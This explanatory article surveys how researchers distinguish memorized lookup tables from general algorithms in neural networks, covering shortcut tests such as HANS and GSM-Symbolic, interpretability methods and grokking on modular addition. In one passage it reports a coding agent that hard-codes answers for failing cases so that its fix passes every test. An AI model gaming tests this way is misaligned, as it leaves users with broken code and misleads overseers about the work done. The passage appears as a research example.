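# How to tell a memorized lookup table from a general algorithm inside a neural network

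## What separates a lookup table from a general rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training gradually changes those weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, but it doesn't specify how the network should produce them. A network that adds numbers correctly may carry out a procedure for addition, or it may store thousands of sums from its training data and look up the answer. The two networks give the same answers on those sums but differ on sums that weren't in the training data, which is usually where people want to rely on them.

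Researchers have two kinds of evidence about whether a network uses a lookup table or a general rule. Behavioral tests use only the network's inputs and outputs, including its output probabilities. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output).

A *lookup table* stores particular outputs for particular inputs, with no computation shared between entries. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses the example of the multiplication tables that children memorize. A pupil who had also memorized every product of two- and three-digit numbers would never need to calculate one. A *general algorithm* is a procedure that gives the right output for every input of a task, including inputs absent from the training data.

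Correct answers on a finite set of inputs cannot distinguish a lookup table from a general rule, because a table can store the right output for every input in the set. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by searching a stored list of all sensible hour-long typed exchanges. In his view, the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" however well it talks. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) traces the idea to a passing remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956.

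A lookup table with a reply to every possible conversation would be too large to build. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) puts a generous upper bound of 10^20 bits on what two people would exchange before one judged the other conscious. A table covering every possible history of that length is finite, but it would not fit in the observable universe, and its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Similarly, a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and one for numbers of up to ten digits has 10^20, while the written procedure for adding column by column stays the same length. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) bases a criterion on this difference in size. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it treats a pattern in data as real if some finite algorithmic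 description compresses the data better than enumeration does and also predicts materially better than chance.

Size is less informative for an actual network, because modern networks have more capacity than they need. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks with millions of parameters fitted randomly assigned labels perfectly. The labels had no pattern to learn, so the networks must have stored them. But the same architecture generalized well when trained on the real labels, so having enough capacity for a lookup table is poor evidence that a network has learned one.

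The remaining questions are whether different inputs share any computation and what happens on inputs with no stored answer. The two are probably related. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls it a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that generalization arises from shared computation. Sharing also affects which answers go wrong when someone tampers with the network. Erasing one entry of a table makes one answer wrong, while breaking the carrying step of an addition procedure causes errors wherever a sum needs a carry.

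### Addition modulo 113

Small arithmetic tasks make the difference easy to measure. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained on 30% of them, about 3,831, and tested on the rest.

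Suppose the network is a pure table. It has correct entries for the 3,831 training pairs and must guess at the remaining 8,938. A random guess is right one time in 113, so the network gets about 79 of those pairs right, or 0.9%. A network that scores 100% on the training pairs and 0.9% on the rest has almost certainly memorized its answers. This comparison is the ordinary *held-out test*, in which the test items come from the same source as the training items but were not used in training. The test detects memorization in the networks of Nanda and colleagues. Early in training, these networks had perfect accuracy on the training pairs and low accuracy on the others. Accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only much later, a delayed jump known as grokking.

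If each entry in the table also answers the same sum in reverse order, so that the entry for 20 + 31 also answers 31 + 20, accuracy on held-out pairs rises from 0.9% to roughly 30%, because about 30% of those pairs have their mirror image in the training set. The network still cannot add. It has only begun to share entries between inputs, which a network can do to varying degrees.

A *bag of heuristics* is a collection of many narrow stored patterns, each applying to part of the input space, whose outputs combine to produce the answer. For adding two numbers from 0 to 99, one pattern might be that a number from 35 to 39 plus a number from 43 to 47 gives something from 78 to 86. Another might be that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 gives something ending in 2. Both apply to 37 + 45, and 82 is the only answer that satisfies both. If the range is divided into blocks of five, 400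 patterns of the first type and 100 of the second are needed to get all 10,000 sums right. Each block pattern covers 25 sums and each last-digit pattern covers 100, while an entry in a lookup table covers only one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use the term for what they found in language models that do arithmetic, and distinguish it from both algorithms and memorization.

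The distinction between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is less firm than the names suggest. In a comment on the 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, about a network trained on the board game Othello, a reader described a textbook circuit that adds binary numbers in a fixed number of parallel steps. If a neural network implements that circuit, each neuron performs a trivial check on the input, with "no algorithm in sight". The reader proposed asking whether a short description can generate the whole list of checks. A few lines of code could generate all 500 patterns above. But a network that had learned them one by one from examples might have only 470, with a few slightly wrong, and no short description would fit that list. In practice, a researcher can hope to find such gaps.

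### How a table can pass for a rule

The held-out test exposes a lookup table of sums modulo 113 because the test pairs are new and the stored entries don't help with them. In less tidy settings, the test can fail in four common ways.

The test items may have leaked into the training data. If half of the test pairs were also training pairs, the pure table would score 50.4%, and if all of them were, it would score 100%. When a language model was trained on much of the public web, outsiders often cannot tell how many of the test items were in its training data. Questions written after training ended avoid this problem.

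The table may store patterns that also cover the test items. If each pattern covers a block of 25 sums, and the network trains on a random 30% of the sums from 0 to 99, the chance that a given block is entirely missing from the training set is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. Nearly every pattern therefore has examples to learn from, and a network that learned them all would pass a held-out test without error, even if no test item leaked into training. That score would be valid for sums in this range, but it wouldn't show whether the network can add 137 and 245, where none of the patterns applies.

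A model may answer a new question by combining memorized parts. For example, a word problem about a train may be absent from the training data even though the model has memorized a template for speed problems and the product it needs. Freeborn lists this recombination of memorized fragments among the explanations that skeptics give when a model appears to understand something. But schoolbook multiplication, which everyone counts as an algorithm, also combines a hundred memorized products. The combining procedure is general if it works for any parts, which researchers can check by swapping in a part, or an order of parts, that the training data lacked.

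Finally, a simpler rule may agree with the intended one on every test item. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but guessed at random when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. Test scores can't distinguish these rules as long as the test pictures follow the training arrangement.

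Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how far they generalize. Some rules solve only the training data. Others also solve test data from the same distribution (*in-distribution*), and a few of these keep working on inputs that differ systematically from the training data (*out-of-distribution*). A pure lookup table fails on held-out data, while a *shortcut* passes that test but fails when the inputs change in ways the task allows. The term "shortcut" describes which function a network computes, not how the network computes it. Counting white pixels, for example, is a general procedure that can be applied to any image, but it is the wrong one for the task. A researcher who finds a clean algorithm inside a network therefore still has to determine which function it computes.

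### The inside of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or numbers) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token's position. Each layer in turn adds something to the vector, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

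Each layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions, for instance from the position of a number to the position after the equals sign. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

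MLPs hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of them that sounds very much like a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V$$

where x is the incoming vector and f the nonlinear function. Each row of K is a *key* and the matching row of V is its *value*. The better the input matches a key, the more of that key's value goes into the output.

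Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token a value promoted most matched the actual next token of its key's strongest passage in at most 3.5% of cases, though this is thousands of times better than chance.

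The same experiments count against taking the word "memory" literally, because most outputs were blends of values. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction matched none of its values' top predictions. When a value did match, the prediction was often a very common word like "of" or the input was very short, so single entries may store a few frequent phrases. The formula also fits any MLP of this shape, including one that carries out part of a real algorithm, so calling a layer a key-value memory does not settle whether it works as a lookup table.

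The reading also works on newer models. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied it to several models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found the neurons about as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to break activations into simpler features. However, a neuron with a clear label may also have other functions, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

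### Methods and their limits

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. Observing requires fewer resources but provides weaker evidence.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as the answer to a sum or the state of a game board. If it succeeds on new inputs, the information is there in readable form, but the model may not use it, and the probe may be computing part of it itself. Ye and colleagues found that probes for properties such as sentiment reached an average accuracy of 0.83 on the MLP neurons of a Gemma 2 model, but still reached 0.80 on an untrained transformer with random weights.

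The *logit lens* applies the network's final output matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, to show which tokens would score highest if the computation ended there. Researchers use it to see how an answer develops from layer to layer, or which tokens a neuron's value promotes. It assumes that the middle layers encode tokens in the same way as the last one. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive, and they found almost no agreement between keys and values in the lower ten layers. An answer that doesn't appear under the lens may still be present in another form.

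*Ablation* removes a component, or fixes its activation at zero or an average value, and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop shows that the model needed the component on the inputs tested, but not what the component computes. A small drop doesn't show that the component is unused, because another component may do the same job.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a different input. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, ran a model on "226 − 68 =" with one component's activation taken from "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component carries information that differs between the two problems and affects the answer. That information could be about either number or the operator, and this pair of inputs can't show which, because all three differ. Patching from "226 − 57 =" instead would narrow it down to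 the second number, because nothing else in the problem changes.

With enough of these experiments researchers can propose a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces what the full model does. Nikankin and colleagues fix everything outside the circuit at its average activation, measure the logit of the correct answer as a share of the highest logit, and compute

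$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here NL(c) is that share with only the circuit c intact, NL(M) is the share for the whole model, and NL(∅) is the share with every component fixed at its average. If the three are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2, the faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.88.

It is easy to read too much into a high figure. The figure is an average over prompts the researchers chose, and Nikankin and colleagues chose only prompts the model answered correctly, so theirs does not cover the model's mistakes. A high figure also shows where the computation happens, but not how it works. A circuit can reproduce the full model perfectly using only stored answers. To find out whether a circuit relies on stored answers, researchers have to work out what its parts respond to, use that to predict how the model will answer inputs they have not tried, and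 then test those predictions.

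## Behavioral tests built to expose shortcuts

A shortcut, by definition, works on the ordinary test, so the test score alone cannot reveal it. Without examining a model's internals, researchers can use signals that need no answer key, such as how confident the model is or how often it agrees with other models. They can also guess which shortcut the model has learned and write test items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

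### Sentence inference and HANS

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (*entailment*), contradicts it, or does neither. Many researchers trained models for this task on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs from crowd workers.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a model could do well on MNLI without working out what the sentences mean. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. The training set has 2,158 pairs that fit this pattern and only 261 that break it. Even those 261 may not teach a model much, because 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle these with a second crude rule about the word "not".

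The researchers built a test set, HANS, around three such heuristics. They generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. They tested four models, including BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Its HANS scores were as follows.

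| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise implies any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: a premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
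| Constituent: a premise implies any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%, and a model that couldn't handle the sentences should score about the same. A score of 4% means that BERT nearly always gave the answer the heuristic predicts, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than a score near 50% would be. BERT didn't always follow the heuristic, though. Within the lexical overlap cases, it got 39% right on one template containing "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

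One way to try to remove these shortcuts is to add HANS-like sentences to the training data. With examples of all 30 templates added, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. But HANS was then an in-distribution test, so McCoy and colleagues also trained models with some templates held back. BERT scored 100% on held-back subject-object swaps, but 0% on held-back passive sentences in two separate runs. One run trained on passives labeled entailment and held back those labeled non-entailment, and the other did the reverse. BERT probably learned a new shortcut from the added data, giving all passives the label of whichever passive template it had seen.

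### A hundred copies of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) examined how much of this is due to chance by training 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training examples. They differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples.

The copies performed similarly on ordinary MNLI items. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. On the lexical overlap cases where the heuristic fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps, they ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Some copies had moved further from the heuristic than others, but none had mastered the syntax. The best overall score of 55% is close to chance, and no copy got more than 4%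 of the passives right.

A difference of about one point on the ordinary test is therefore almost useless for predicting which copy will handle "The doctor visited the lawyer". The result also limits what can be concluded from studying the inside of a single trained network, because a mechanism found in one copy may be missing from another with the same architecture, training data and test score.

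### Altered mathematics problems

Changing the numbers in a published math problem should expose a model that has stored the answer, or a solution that fits only the original numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models this way using GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each.

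For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested that some test problems had leaked into the training data, and hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from training rather than reasoning logically. However, the drop in scores on the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

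Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65% across the models tested. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This looks like a shortcut in which a number with a qualifying phrase triggers an operation, whether or not the question calls for one.

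The evidence from changed numbers has held up less well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After they accounted for number size, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. With one small model, phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to an interpreter, so it probably struggled with calculation. In the end, only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from training. The researchers did not retest the problems that contained irrelevant remarks, so their criticism does not apply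 to those results.

The 12 models without a significant change don't necessarily solve the problems by a general rule either. One hundred templates is a small sample, and generating more versions of each adds little because differences between templates account for about three quarters of the variation in success on GSM-Symbolic, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) puts the standard error of a score on 100 templates at 2.29 percentage points and estimates that halving it would take about 400 templates. Comparing originals and variants of the same templates cancels some of this noise, but a small real drop could still go unnoticed.

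A model that solves a problem only some of the time can also look as if it memorized the answer. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers in problems that the tested model or a source model had already solved. If a model solves a problem on 80% of its tries, and the problem enters the test because the first try succeeded, the model will then fail one time in five even with the same numbers. Running the original problem again gives the right baseline. *Beyond Compression* (2026) includes this baseline. For each of 100 competition problems, a model gets 48 tries at the original wording, 48 spread over three paraphrases, and 48 spread over three versions with changed numbers.

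Another approach is to compare how often a model solves only the original version of a problem with how often it solves only a rewritten version. *MathAdv* (2026) does this with theorem-proving problems that experts rewrote without changing the mathematics. If the failures came from random inconsistency, the two counts should be about equal. Most models more often solved only the original, although the counts were small.

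Even a well-controlled test can find only the shortcuts that its changes break. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, which leave the original solution method intact, from hard changes, which keep the wording similar but require a different and more difficult method. A shortcut that works on the original problem can still work after a simple change but fail after a hard one. However, failing the hard version doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because that version is also a harder problem.

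How much a model's performance drops also depends on the type of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied seven types of change to the GSM-Symbolic seed problems and tested four models, the strongest of which was o4-mini, now an old model. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and odd formatting well. All four did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or the problem rested on an impossible premise. When the premise was impossible, they tended to compute an answer anyway.

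### Right once and right every time

Current models make far fewer elementary mistakes, so those mistakes are harder to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or rearranging letters. The researchers wrote the questions to be easy for people, and at least three of four human raters solved the lead question of each family. They kept only questions that at least one model from a panel of mid-2026 systems had answered wrong, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday questions.

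They gave 18 models six tries at each question. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The stricter measure is the probability that a model is right 16 times out of 16, with four tries at each of the four questions in a family. For a question with c correct answers in six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

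and the family's score is the product of its four values. One wrong answer in six gives 5/15, so a family with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only one third. On this measure the five best models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of that fall occurs because small error rates compound over 16 tries. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, while the model got the other three right on every try. A model that lacked the skill should instead fail several questions in a family. The failures weren't simply random either, because different models often failed on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. The scores cannot show why that question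 was hard for most models.

Stored answers explain only a small part of the errors. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to label the causes of wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. In 8%, the tested model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered condition. The labels are approximate, but a second labeling model found nearly the same share of visual errors.

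*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) more directly tests for the habit of answering the familiar version of a question. Nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but 50.7% on questions that sound like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. Models that could complete more of the genuine riddles almost word for word also solved more of them. This suggests recall, but with only nine models, it may also be that the more capable ones do better at both.

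The amount of reasoning a model writes before answering can also change its score a great deal. With the same weights, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the mathematical and symbolic families under the strict measure at high reasoning effort, and 55.1% at low effort. For vision, the drop was only about three points. A score therefore depends on both the weights and the reasoning budget, which makes it harder to compare with a circuit found in a single pass through the network.

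### Agreement between models

HANS and its successors all require known correct answers, which are often unavailable. For example, a hospital that wants to use an image classifier on its own scans has plenty of scans but may have no labels for them.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data. Miller and colleagues had earlier observed that when many models are plotted by their accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Drawing that line requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues avoided this by plotting agreement instead, which is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. When accuracies lay on a line, agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

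The line for accuracy has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b$$

where ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion to the matching point on a normal curve, which straightens the plot. A user measures how often pairs of models agree on familiar data and on shifted data, fits a and b to those figures, and then inserts the known in-distribution accuracy of the model of interest. For small photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A model with 90% accuracy on clear pictures should therefore get about 81% on foggy ones. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 80%.

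Where the agreements lay on a line, the estimates were off by at most two percentage points on average. Users can check the agreements without labels, so they can tell when the estimates may be less reliable. On Camelyon17, a set of cancer tissue images, neither the accuracies nor the agreements lay near a line. The estimates were worse there, though still better than those of competing methods, some of which use the models' confidence.

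Models that share a shortcut agree with one another, so measuring agreement can miss the shortcut. In the HANS study, two of the older models each got 1% right on the lexical overlap cases where the heuristic fails. Because there are only two possible labels, both models must have given the same wrong label on at least about 98% of those cases. Someone without the labels would have seen nearly perfect agreement. A line based on ordinary accuracy also could not have separated the 100 copies of BERT, because they all scored nearly the same on that measure.

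Confidence is easy to record, so it is a natural alternative to circuit-based measures, but it can fail in a similar way. Although models are typically less confident on unfamiliar inputs, they can remain confident when a shortcut fits the input well. For example, a model that relies on word overlap could confidently judge that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from the premise, because every word of it appears there.

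A test built for the suspected shift avoids this problem, but someone has to think of the shift first. McCoy and colleagues had a specific idea about word overlap, and HANS would have missed a different shortcut. Someone also has to supply correct labels. Templates can produce them automatically for simple sentences and sums, but richer questions take considerable work. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 complete families and kept 136 after human raters and auditors reviewed them.

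### The case for behavioral tests, and a doubt about mechanisms

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should evaluate AI agents as behavioral scientists study people and animals, by observing them, changing their surroundings and working out their strategies. One of their examples resembles the difference between a lookup table and a rule. Two coding agents fix a bug, and both fixes pass every test, but one agent has hard-coded answers for the failing cases while the other has repaired the underlying fault. The hard-coded fix will break on the next unusual input.

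They define M as the score and φ as the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents can have the same M but a different φ, then M does not identify φ. A behavioral test adds a second measurement, B, taken from the agent's actions, which must differ whenever φ differs. This standard is demanding, though the bug fix meets it easily because anyone can read the code the agent wrote. HANS meets it only for the heuristics it targets, and a network that answers in one step provides no series of actions to inspect.

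Cherep and colleagues think mechanistic interpretability complements behavioral testing. It can support strong claims about causes inside a system, they argue, but researchers find it difficult to turn those claims into descriptions of behavior that hold across environments and tasks. They suggest using mechanistic work to explain the patterns that behavioral tests find. Długosz and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their results. They offer several possible explanations for why models do worse when numbers are changed, and say that confirming any of them would take methods such as activation patching.

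That doubt is reasonable because a circuit found on one set of prompts may not explain what the model does on others. But the copies of BERT show that a model's internals can at least reflect a difference in how it generalizes. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the *loss landscape*, which maps every possible setting of the weights to its error on the training task. The copies that did relatively well on the lexical overlap cases and those that failed badly lie in separate basins, or low regions. Sorting the copies by basin gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by HANS score. But the basins alone don't show which group handles syntax better, so the researchers still needed HANS to find out.

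## Modular addition: watching a network replace its table with a rule

Modular addition has a complete mathematical description, so researchers know what a correct solution would look like inside a network. Researchers studying BERT did not, because nobody has such a description of how to judge whether one English sentence implies another. Modular addition is also a small enough task that researchers can run a network on every possible input. These networks first memorize and later generalize, so researchers can compare the same network before and after the change.

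### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables. One table listed x divided by y modulo 97 for every pair of numbers. The researchers trained the network on some of the entries and held back the rest. Each number was an abstract symbol, with no indication that 12 comes after 11, so the network could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it.

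When the network trained on half of the division table, its accuracy on those entries was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other entries barely changed until about step 100,000 and became near-perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Someone who stopped training at step 50,000 would have seen ordinary memorization.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, shrinking the training set by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose roughly together, so a network can learn a rule without any visible delay. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other settings. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks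 never generalized before training ended, even with 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of some networks in two dimensions. For a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle, but the plot didn't show how the network used the circle.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm learned by a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, trained on addition modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, just as moving a clock's hour hand three hours forward from 10 brings it to 1.

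The embedding matrix, which gives each input number its vector, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb for inputs a and b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the *frequency*, which sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The attention and MLP layers then combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

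$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. The network computes it for several frequencies and adds the results.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with frequency 1. One step is a seventh of a circle, or 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. That is an angle of 102.9°, or two steps, so the answer is 2. The table shows the score of each candidate answer, with a second frequency added for comparison.

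| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick 2, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. The gap is much smaller modulo 113, where two wrong answers would score 0.998 whichever single frequency the network used. Different frequencies favor different wrong answers, so using several widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. The main network studied by Nanda and colleagues used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

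This algorithm still contains a lookup table. The embedding matrix stores the sine of 20 times w, so the network never calculates it. But this table needs only 113 entries, one per number, whereas a table of sums needs 12,769. Every sum involving 20 uses the entry for 20, and all sums go through the same steps after that.

Much of the evidence comes from Fourier analysis, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. A weighted sum of the cosine scores predicted for these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss (a measure of error based on the probability given to the right answer) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 ×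 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. If the network uses this algorithm, its output weights should read from only ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). This is unusually strong evidence for a proposed mechanism, partly because the researchers could check it on every possible input.

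### Two losses and three phases

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how far the rule had developed in each copy of the network saved earlier in training.

To compute the *restricted loss*, they ran a saved copy of the network on all 12,769 pairs and wrote its logits as a sum of waves in a and b. They set every term to zero except the constant and the 20 terms for the five frequencies, then computed the loss from the rebuilt logits. A low restricted loss means the network could already answer well using the rule alone.

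The *excluded loss* is instead the loss on the training pairs alone after the five frequencies are removed from the logits. A memorized table's contribution should be spread over thousands of terms, so removing a few of them should hardly matter. A network that relies on the rule should have a high loss without them.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
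|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network still gets the same training pairs right, but the rising excluded loss shows that it relies more and more on the rule. Test accuracy doesn't reflect this change for about 8,000 epochs. It stays low because the memorized part still contributes to every logit, and that contribution is useless on unseen pairs. In the cleanup phase, the network loses the memorized part, probably because of weight decay, and test accuracy jumps. A network that fails a held-out test may therefore already contain most of a general algorithm.

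However, anyone who has the network's output probabilities for all pairs and knows which frequencies to keep could compute both losses without access to the weights. Researchers identified those frequencies by taking apart the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no way to predict when the jump will come.

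The sum of the squared weights can be computed without such hindsight, and it also fell during circuit formation. It is much less informative, though, because a falling sum is consistent with a rule forming but doesn't show that the network has a rule or which rule it is.

### Clock and Pizza

The analysis covers one network design, and a small change to that design can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and named the algorithm described above the *Clock*. The Clock has to multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention makes this possible because each head multiplies the vectors it moves by weights computed from the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed those weights at a constant, attention could only add the two vectors, but the network still reached 100% accuracy.

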